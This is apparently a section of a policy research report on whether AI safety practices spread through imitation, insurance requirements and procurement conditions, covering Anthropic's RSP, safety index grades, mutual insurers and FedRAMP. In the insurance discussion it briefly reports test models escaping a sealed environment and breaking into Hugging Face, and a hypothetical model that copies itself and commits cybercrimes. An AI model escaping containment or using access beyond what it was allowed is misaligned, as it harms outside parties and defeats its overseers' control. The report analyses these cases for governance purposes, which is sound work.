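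One aim was to discipline Anthropic itself by making safeguards a condition of training and launching models. The company judged this a success. To meet its level 3 standard, it built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block material on chemical and biological weapons. It put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 and found their cost reasonable.

Anthropic also wanted to start a race to the top, in which rivals would introduce similar policies that might grow into industry standards or laws. It counts this as a success too, pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", that some companies built comparable bioweapons classifiers, and that California, New York and the EU now require frameworks. "A few months" is accurate for OpenAI but generous for Google DeepMind, which took eight months. Anthropic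 is also assessing its own influence, and other companies may have had other reasons for adopting similar policies.

The third aim, to create agreement about danger through capability thresholds, failed. Anthropic had expected that a company whose model crossed a threshold could show its evidence to other developers and to governments. But Anthropic's models approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

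Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with safeguards too demanding for one company, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. It concluded that government action had been slow and that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. The third version of the RSP therefore separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and drops an earlier commitment to pause.

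These results suggest a limit to leading by example. Anthropic's rivals followed it in writing policies and, in some cases, building classifiers, both of which it had found it could afford to do alone. Its example had much less effect on the measures that most required others to follow, which no company could afford or carry out alone.

Competition may also improve safety without any company setting an example. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that annoy customers, such as a model that ignores instructions, but customers have much less reason to notice or pay for a safeguard that stops someone else from making a weapon.

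### Imitation or a common cause

Frameworks might keep spreading without outside help if developers adopted them because their rivals had, but adoption could stall if developers were all responding to the same government and that government lost interest. The evidence points to different causes at different times.

Imitation best explains why the earliest followers adopted frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published theirs before the Seoul summit, and both built their policies around capability thresholds, as Anthropic had. But all three had made the White House commitments in July 2023, so they were under some of the same pressure. The bioweapons classifiers may be better evidence of imitation, because neither the Seoul promise nor the disclosure laws specified them.

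A shared adviser could also have produced similar policies. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices* mentions that the organisation had been consulting "with several parties" about the idea. If several developers received the same advice, their policies could resemble one another even if none had paid attention to the others. CSIS offers a similar explanation for the convergence of laws and voluntary codes, which it calls "coevolution". For instance, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Many of the same companies and civil society groups took part in both places.

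Government pressure explains most of the later adoption. Meta had made the White House commitments in 2023 and had seen three rivals publish frameworks, but it published its own only when a deadline it had agreed to was near. The jump in METR's count between August 2024 and March 2025 fits the same pattern. The pressure had limits, since six signatories missed the Paris deadline, apparently without consequence.

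Government pressure and imitation are hard to separate because the governments in Seoul were asking for something that leading companies already had. CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of several rounds of negotiation with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. Anthropic's example may have influenced Meta through governments, which could ask for a framework more confidently once three companies had shown that one was feasible. If so, Anthropic did influence the later adopters, but that influence depended on governments demanding compliance.

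Companies may also have adopted frameworks to prepare for regulation or to shape it. This explains the 2026 revisions better than the original policies, most of which appeared before California or New York had passed a law. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on June 2, 2026, one day after an executive order on AI and in the same week as the draft Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A developer that already has a framework gains if the law requires something similar, because its rivals then have to bear the cost too. Expected regulation could also have influenced the original policies, since in 2023 the EU was already negotiating rules for general-purpose models and OpenAI was publicly calling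 for licences.

The US administration that took office in 2025 opposed most AI regulation, and the international summits turned from safety towards investment and adoption, but METR's count of frameworks did not fall. This is some evidence that pressure from Washington was not the only thing sustaining them. Companies may have kept their frameworks because California and the EU were introducing their own requirements that year, and because withdrawing a published policy attracts more attention than never writing one.

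### Which benefits grow with the number of adopters

A network effect is part of *r*, the gain from each fellow adopter, so it shrinks when adopters leave. One-off learning from another company instead lowers *c*, the cost of the practice. If Anthropic publishes a method for building classifiers, the next developer saves money whether two companies use the method or ten, and keeps the saving even if Anthropic stops using it. In the six-developer example, cutting *c* from 4 to 2 would reduce the tipping point from 4 to 3, and it would stay there whatever Anthropic did next.

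Frameworks were easy to copy mostly because the learning only had to be done once. Any company can read the existing policies, and METR has written example drafts, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier. Writing a framework also takes little effort compared with following it. A document that is easy to write and pleases governments can spread to twelve companies without any network effect, so its spread is weak evidence that a more demanding practice would also spread.

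A shared evaluation is useful to a company even if nobody else uses it, but its scores become more informative as more developers take the same test, because customers and governments can then compare models. The best place to run shared tests in the United States is probably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that by mid-2026 had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But comparison requires some agreement about what counts as dangerous, and Anthropic's experience with biological thresholds shows how hard that is to reach. Company frameworks also set different thresholds, many of them without numbers, so the network effect is probably small for now.

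AI developers could lower the price of audits by sharing a pool of auditors. Suppose, in an invented example, that maintaining a team able to audit a frontier developer costs $12 million a year, and each audit costs a further $2 million. If clients share the fixed cost equally, a single client pays $14 million, two pay $8 million each, three pay $6 million, and six pay $4 million. Any service with a high fixed cost follows this pattern. When a second client joins, the first client's bill falls by $6 million, but when a sixth joins, the other five save only $400,000 each. Sharing auditors would therefore help most in getting audits started. Once all six companies took part, one company's departure would hardly raise the price for the rest, so they would have little reason to leave too.

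In the short run, more adopters may make audits worse. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the same day, and few people have the right skills. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic wants reviewers who know AI safety research deeply and have no major conflicts of interest. METR lists at least three reviews of Anthropic's work from 2026. If a few such groups have to serve every developer at once, companies may compete for their time or settle for less qualified auditors. The pool will grow only if auditors expect the demand to last, and the accord doesn't commit anyone to a second audit.

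Exchanging information about threats comes closest to a pure network effect, since each company sees attacks that the others miss. But it also creates an incentive to free-ride. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its models that it has stopped, and a rival can read them without publishing anything itself. The exchange encourages adoption only if companies that contribute nothing benefit less from it. The regular meetings under the accord might encourage adoption if the signatories share more in private than they publish.

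Keeping standards private, however, makes it harder for them to spread, because companies outside the group can't adopt rules they haven't seen. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the resulting rules private and that smaller developers objected. Such secrecy also gives companies a stronger incentive to belong to the group.

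Some developers seem to care how many others take part. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, partly because some safeguards do society little good if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. The public benefit of a safeguard therefore grows with the number of adopters, but a developer gets its share whether or not it adopts. The deterrent to adopting is the business it could lose to holdouts, *d* in the formula.

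### Published frameworks and actual conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of companies' documents with their behaviour. For the July edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

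| Company | Published framework | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | D− | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D− | F |
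| Mistral | No | F | F | F | F |

The risk assessment column is the most useful for judging conduct, because it covers tests that companies have run on their current models rather than promises. All five companies with a framework scored above an F, and all four without one got an F. This is some evidence that frameworks and testing go together, but it doesn't show that writing a framework causes a company to test more. A company that cares about severe risks, or has more money to spend on them, would probably do both.

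xAI shows how little a framework can mean. It has published one and still received a lower overall grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which haven't. The reviewers found no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about deployment, so a model could cross a threshold without any effect on its release. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and the handling of incidents. Frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, so they may have little influence there, and the institute attributes much of the two Chinese companies' rating to Chinese regulation.

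Fuller safety frameworks mostly did not bring better grades from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, but only Meta got a better overall grade than in the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI from D to F. The comparison is imperfect because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Testing can lapse even at a leading company. The winter edition ranked Anthropic first in every area but criticised its latest round of risk assessment for omitting a trial of how much its models help people do dangerous things.

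The index has weaknesses as a measure of conduct. It relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly in secret will do badly. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed. The same reviewers grade both the frameworks and the testing, and a good impression of one may influence the grade for the other. But other assessments are no more favorable. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B− and other leading developers a C or worse, and a review by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

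A framework can also be too narrow to affect a company's decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* points out that, under Meta's policy, a model exceeds a risk threshold only if it has all the abilities a given attack requires. A model that helps with only one important step would not trigger the corresponding safeguards, so Meta could follow the policy fully and seldom have to do anything.

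Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took a safety measure without having a framework on METR's list. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. Moonshot was not a Seoul signatory, and the Future of Life Institute didn't grade it, so neither a count of frameworks nor the institute's index would reflect this measure.

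Removing dangerous material from the training data suits a company that lets anyone download its models, because it changes the model itself. Anthropic could limit its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected organisations. Once Moonshot had released Kimi's weights in November, it could no longer control who used the model, and users could remove any filter placed around it. Even if Moonshot removes dangerous material, an attacker can still download whichever open model is best at hacking, so the measure protects the public much better if other developers of open models also adopt it. Moonshot has to accept any loss of capability whether or not other developers do.

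## Can insurers make safety practices a condition of cover?

Insurers have made safety practices a condition of cover for buildings, boilers and nuclear power stations, and in principle they could do the same for frontier AI. Liability insurance pays what a company owes to the people it harms, so an insurer saves money on claims when a developer takes more care. The insurer can pass on part of that saving as a lower premium, which could give the developer a financial reason to do safety work that its customers wouldn't pay for.

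Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its accidents. This is called moral hazard, and regulation by insurance works only if the insurer prevents more harm than this effect adds. A further problem is that nobody sells enough cover for severe harm from frontier AI.

### How an insurer influences its customers

Before selling a policy, an insurer asks what could go wrong and what the customer does to prevent it. A cyber insurer, for instance, asks how a company encrypts its data and how employees log in. If the insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones, it can charge the careful ones less. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results.

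An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor login, in which users need a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This is simpler than a risk-based premium because the insurer only has to check that the safeguard is there, not estimate how much it reduces the risk. But it gives a company no reason to do more than what the insurer requires.

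Insurers can continue to monitor customers after selling them a policy. Some car insurers offer a discount to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Safer drivers are more likely to accept, and a US study cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that those who did became 30% safer still. If a customer breaks the terms of a policy, the insurer can refuse the customer's claim. Policies also often leave the customer to pay part of each loss, so the customer still has some reason to be careful.

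Some insurers also pay for safety research. US car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. No single driver would pay for crash tests, but a few insurers that together cover most drivers gain enough from fewer crashes to justify the expense. Frontier developers have a similar problem, because each pays for its own safety research while its rivals share the benefit.

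### Could cover become cheaper as more developers buy it?

In the six-developer example, an insurance discount that grew with each adopter helped sustain adoption. Claims data could produce such a discount. Insurers charge more when they can't estimate a risk, and every policyholder adds to the record of what went wrong and which safeguards were in place. A common standard could also produce one, because more customers would share the cost of writing it and training inspectors.

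Claims data would help much less with catastrophes. If six developers each had a 0.2% chance of causing one in any year, an insurer that covered them all would see one about every 83 years, far too rarely to learn which practices prevent them. Near misses are more common, but insurers can learn from them only if companies report them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends a national database of AI incidents modeled on the one for US aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that database tens of thousands of reports a year, in exchange for anonymity and some protection from penalties.

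Competition between insurers weakens the feedback. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors who are sceptical of regulation by insurance, point out that when an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can win that customer with a lower premium and benefit from the reduced risk. An insurer that covers a whole industry doesn't have this problem.

Cover for businesses that use AI could become more expensive as more of them buy it. If 1,000 insured companies rely on the same AI model, one defect could harm all of them, so each new customer adds to the largest loss the insurer might face. By contrast, a fire insurer with 1,000 customers doesn't expect all their buildings to burn down at once.

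### A developer that can't pay for the harm it causes

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it might cause. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution reduces expected harm by $500 million a year, so society gains if the developer pays for it. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by only $50 million a year, and the developer decides against it.

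Now suppose the developer has to carry $250 billion of liability insurance, at a premium equal to the expected claims. It then pays every year for the risk of a remote loss that it could never have paid in full. The premium is $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it. The precaution costs less than that reduction, so the developer accepts.

The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because the premium is far more than the $100 million a year it expects to lose uninsured, and most of the cover would protect other people. The table shows that the result also depends on the amount of cover. The total saving includes the developer's own $50 million, because $500 billion of harm would use up its assets even after any of these policies paid out.

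| Liability cover | Fall in yearly premium | Total yearly saving | Does the developer pay $200m for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50m | No |
| $300m | $0.3m | $50.3m | No |
| $20bn | $20m | $70m | No |
| $250bn | $250m | $300m | Yes |

Nobody offers $250 billion of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion commercially, by combining several policies. The capital behind all US property and liability insurance is around $1.1 trillion, so a $250 billion policy would put almost a quarter of it at risk. The $300 million row is closer to what frontier developers have. That was the limit of OpenAI's cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites.

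With $20 billion of cover, insurance changes the developer's decision only if the precaution costs between $50 million and $70 million a year. A low limit also weakens the insurer's incentive. If the developer took the precaution, the insurer would save only $20 million a year in expected claims, so it has little reason to insist on one that costs ten times as much.

### Where insurance might reduce harm

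Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a framework for explaining why insurance has reduced harm in some industries and not in others. The framework considers why companies take too little care, and then whether insurers are able and willing to correct this. It suggests that insurers can help most where rare, severe accidents hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Customers who receive a faulty product can go elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to improve it even without insurance, but bystanders don't have that influence.

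One of Trout's hypothetical examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. A similar but milder incident occurred seven months after the paper appeared. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, as CSIS notes, so it could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere.

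Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, or being unable to pay the damages one owes, was not the industry's main problem. Trout's paper tests whether companies could pay $20 billion, since insurers could cover about that much. In 2025 Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid it, though several start-ups probably couldn't. The result is better evidence of what insurance can fix than of how much harm AI could do, and a $500 billion loss would be far harder for any of these companies to pay.

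The paper gives more weight to competition for market share, the overconfidence of young companies and the tendency of safety research to benefit rivals. It also argues that one serious accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, but that each company would rather let others pay for prevention. Insurers aren't competing for that market and must by law hold capital against rare losses, so they may judge such risks more soberly.

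Studies of pollution insurance give the framework some support. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has had little benefit or made matters worse, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced accidents. Frontier models may be harder for insurers to assess, however, because they change every few months, whereas a storage tank changes little from year to year and an inspector can recognize a bad one.

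*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) offers nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price a risk with very little data. In the 1970s, insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Insurers did much worse with terrorism before September 11, 2001, because they hadn't considered an attack on that scale.

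Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it, but the company could gain from policies that increase demand for AI cover.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent, since it also deals with fast-changing software and with incidents that companies prefer to keep quiet. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance did little to make customers safer. Insurers had poor data, because companies rarely had to report incidents other than breaches of personal data. They assessed customers through long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and many kept using them because more intrusive checks might have driven customers away. Because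 insurers couldn't measure risk well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so improving security often didn't lower a company's premium.

After an attack, insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation. The most troubling part of this record is that these lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff obtains the information. Omitting it may reduce what the customer owes, but it deprives insurers of the evidence they need to learn which safeguards work. Abraham and Schwarcz had earlier collected examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win business or encouraged customers to comply only superficially.

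Insurers' record on multi-factor login counts in their favour. Trout notes that cyber insurers came to agree on requiring it, along with software that watches computers for signs of attack. They also now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require multi-factor login, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Both claims can be true, because insurers can spread a useful practice without being able to measure its effect. Requiring multi-factor login on a questionnaire can still produce adoption only on paper, since a company might answer yes when it protects its email this way but leaves an old server with only a password.

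None of this shows how much safer insured companies became. To measure that, researchers would have to compare break-ins at similar companies with and without insurance, or before and after an insurer imposed a requirement. Even then, companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. In a 2021 study cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham examined insurers' use of new data and technology and judged the effect on insurers' behaviour "largely symbolic".

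Insurers' profits are a poor guide to their customers' security. The cyber insurance industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. An insurer can make money by charging large companies more than small ones, even if none of them becomes safer. Trout argues that such crude premiums would still discourage AI companies from excessive activity, such as deploying models too widely. That might reduce risk, but the premiums wouldn't reward a developer for adopting a safety practice.

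Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder to insure than cyber risks. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model wrote the malware, and experts agree on few safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer governments to require companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

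Most AI insurance is for businesses that use or sell AI products, not for the companies that train frontier models. Until recently, many of these businesses had unplanned cover for AI because their ordinary liability policies didn't mention it. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. Regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. However, not every insurer with permission plans to use it yet. AIG secured the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

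In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most brokers' clients hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

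An exclusion doesn't promote any safety practice. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that rules out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so careful businesses lose cover as well as careless ones. A business may respond by using less AI or by using it uninsured.

Specialist insurers come closer to regulation by insurance. Underwriters at Beazley ask businesses how they govern their AI as a condition of cover. AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover per customer and requires the customer to be certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

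AIUC-1 could become self-reinforcing if enough corporate buyers ask for it. A company selling AI agents would then need the certificate to win business, and evaluators could spread their costs over more customers. AIUC also loses money if its standard is too weak, though no more than $50 million per customer. But a standard for agents that businesses sell has little bearing on whether a frontier developer should train a more dangerous model.

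Insurers of ordinary businesses could put some pressure on frontier developers by refusing to cover a product unless the model behind it met certain standards. To do that, they would need to know enough about the models to tell them apart. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which concluded that insurers don't know enough. Some of the most capable models are available only to selected organisations, and many public tests have become too easy to show differences between the rest.

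The market may improve with time. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. But the cyber market took about 20 years to develop, and its effect on security is still disputed.

### Cover for frontier developers

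According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion that the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic also warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry is able to pay.

A large developer can insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for some of their technology risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing so. A captive can help a company set money aside for losses, but it isn't independent enough to demand a safety practice that its owner doesn't want. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that captives will do little or nothing about developers' overconfidence or the race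 for market share.

Developers also use contracts to leave much of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. The customer or its insurer bears any loss above that limit, so OpenAI's own insurer has less reason to require safety practices. These terms don't bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, who can still sue, though they may have to prove that the developer was negligent.

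### Compulsory insurance or licensed verifiers?

Since a judgment-proof developer won't buy cover that mainly protects other people, some supporters of regulation by insurance want governments to require it. Weil (2026) argues for this in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, over a rival proposal in which governments license private verifiers and developers hire one to check their safety. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire verifiers.

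Weil compares these verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. A verifier that wants a developer's repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient. An insurer can lose money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to be accurate.

Supporters of licensed verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that tests electrical products and other goods. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and the system still works because people don't want to buy products that might hurt them. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who aren't the developer's customers.

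Under Weil's proposal, each policy would last a year and cover a developer's whole business. A new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights or an unexpected capability would trigger a fresh assessment. The insurer could hire an independent firm to do this, so Weil's proposal can be combined with the one for licensed verifiers. CSIS favours licensed verifiers partly because they could give insurers information that insurers can't get themselves. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the verifier model, sponsored the CSIS research.

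Bova and colleagues thought private regulators were most likely to work if they kept their fee unless they missed unsafe behaviour, and insurers have a similar incentive. But this incentive depends on mistakes coming to light. An insurer that ignored a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe would have about a 96% chance of going 20 years without having to pay a claim for one, and it could undercut more careful rivals throughout. Cyber insurers' reluctance to ask intrusive questions suggests that developers could shop for a lenient insurer as easily as for a lenient verifier.

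Weil accepts that the most extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums, and therefore proposes that insurers be required to disclose their risk assessments and be held liable for false ones, and that public oversight of those risks continue. Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment during tests, would make catastrophes less likely. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since a more dangerous model could exploit the same weakness. Biological weapons are a harder case, because a large accident may not be preceded by smaller ones that give insurers a reason to act.

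### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

A badly designed insurance mandate could achieve very little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers one that requires a wide range of AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them and spread their attention over many small customers, while the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own. The paper proposes instead a mandate that covers only the few companies at the frontier and only specific catastrophic risks. Each company would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, with no captives and no exclusions for harms such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure.

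Insurers might not supply this cover. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of it, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, and therefore proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If developers refused, the government could make existing insurers cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

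Members of a mutual insurer help pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. They can also share the cost of research and lend the insurer engineers who understand the technology. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards and that members review one another's incidents. Growth in membership could be self-reinforcing, since each new member would add capital and reduce everyone's share of the fixed costs.

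A developer that thinks itself careful may not want to join a mutual that also insures a company to which the Future of Life Institute gave an F. The mutual could charge riskier members more or refuse companies that don't meet its standards, but to do so fairly it would have to measure their risk well enough. US law also limits its ability to exclude companies because, as Trout notes, insurers' partial exemption from antitrust law doesn't extend to boycotts.

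A mutual could also help entrench weak practices. Where victims must prove negligence, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can then keep claims down by making every member meet the current standard while discouraging any from raising it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recognises this danger and favours making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so the insurer can reduce claims only by reducing harm.

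Developers could form a mutual insurer without waiting for a mandate, but US nuclear operators formed theirs only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

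## Can large customers make safety practices a condition of sale?

A large customer can refuse to deal with a developer that lacks a safety practice, just as an insurer can. The US government has used procurement conditions to improve its suppliers' cybersecurity, though this took many years and some suppliers falsely claimed to comply. Most conditions that AI buyers set protect their own data and operations. The most forceful use of purchasing power over an AI developer so far was the US Defense Department's attempt in 2026 to remove Anthropic's limits on how a model may be used.

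### From tender to penalty

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy an AI model, and wants the developer to test every new version for the ability to help make biological weapons. The ministry first puts this in its tender, the document that invites bids. It can require the tests of every bidder or award extra points for them, in which case a cheaper bidder that doesn't run them might still win. The winner then signs a contract with a clause that specifies which tests it must run, before which releases, and how soon the ministry must see the results.

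The ministry also has to decide what evidence to accept. The weakest evidence is the developer's own statement, known as self-attestation. A certificate from an outside assessor is stronger, and a right to audit lets the ministry inspect the test records itself. If the developer hasn't done the tests, the ministry can withhold payment, end the contract or exclude the developer from later tenders. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss.

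### How a condition reaches other customers

Suppliers often find it cheaper to sell everyone the same product. A stricter misuse filter might cost a developer $1 million a year if only the ministry gets it and $5 million if all customers do. If maintaining two versions of the model costs another $6 million, the developer saves $2 million by giving everyone the filter.

Making safety practices a condition of sale works best for practices that apply to the model itself. A test for dangerous capabilities, for example, covers every customer who uses the tested version. But developers can write new terms of use for each contract, and they can afford to make separate versions for very large buyers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users.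 Claude Gov had looser terms of use than the commercial models. Its monitoring couldn't block requests, and it recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see.

A buyer can also require its supplier to pass a condition on to subcontractors, so that it reaches companies the buyer has never dealt with. Other buyers may then copy the clause instead of writing their own. Suppliers that already have evidence that they meet the condition can reuse it with little extra work, so each copy is easier to accept than the original. Private companies can spread conditions in the same way, as the payment card networks did with security rules for shops.

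### What limits a buyer's influence

The first limit is the buyer's share of the supplier's revenue. A developer would probably adopt a safety practice that costs $10 million to keep a customer that brings in $100 million a year. It would probably refuse to delay a release by a month for that customer if the delay cost it $500 million in other sales.

A buyer also needs to be able to switch suppliers. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a supplier that chooses how easy its AI system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer insists on a minimum level of auditability and, after buying, decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worthwhile only if evidence of harm gives the buyer some recourse, such as compensation or a credible threat to switch. The model divides the value of that recourse by 1 + *s*, where *s* is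 the switching cost.

The supplier in this model meets the procurement minimum exactly, because making its system easier to audit costs money and exposes it to penalties. A buyer monitors less when switching suppliers is hard, so the supplier also spends less on preventing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", which is close to adoption on paper. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. In the other three cases the supplier meets the same procurement minimum, but the chance of harm is 37% with a switching cost of 9, 27% with a switching cost of 1, and zero with a switching cost of 1 and strong independent audits.

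The equations also imply that a buyer that can't easily leave can still reduce the chance of harm by demanding better evidence at the start. A buyer with a switching cost of 9 could reduce it to about 19% by raising its minimum from 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and have no data on real contracts.

Buyers may also be unable to check what they receive. The Defense Department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it, so the department could judge how well Claude did the tasks it was needed for. Judging whether a developer has tested thoroughly for rare and dangerous behaviour is much harder. When the department's dispute with Anthropic reached an appeals court, one judge called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk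 Label*.

### FedRAMP

Before 2011, each US federal agency assessed the security of its cloud services separately, so a company might have to repeat the process for every agency it sold to. In December 2011 the White House budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to replace these assessments with one that all agencies could use. A provider implements a standard list of security controls, 323 of them at the middle of three levels, and pays an accredited assessor to test them. An agency reviews the results and authorises the service. Other agencies can then rely on the same results, and the provider keeps reporting on its security.

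FedRAMP has a network effect among buyers. Each agency that accepts an authorisation makes it more valuable to the provider, which can sell to that agency without another full assessment. Texas has copied the idea with its own programme, and a nonprofit now called GovRAMP runs a similar one for state and local governments.

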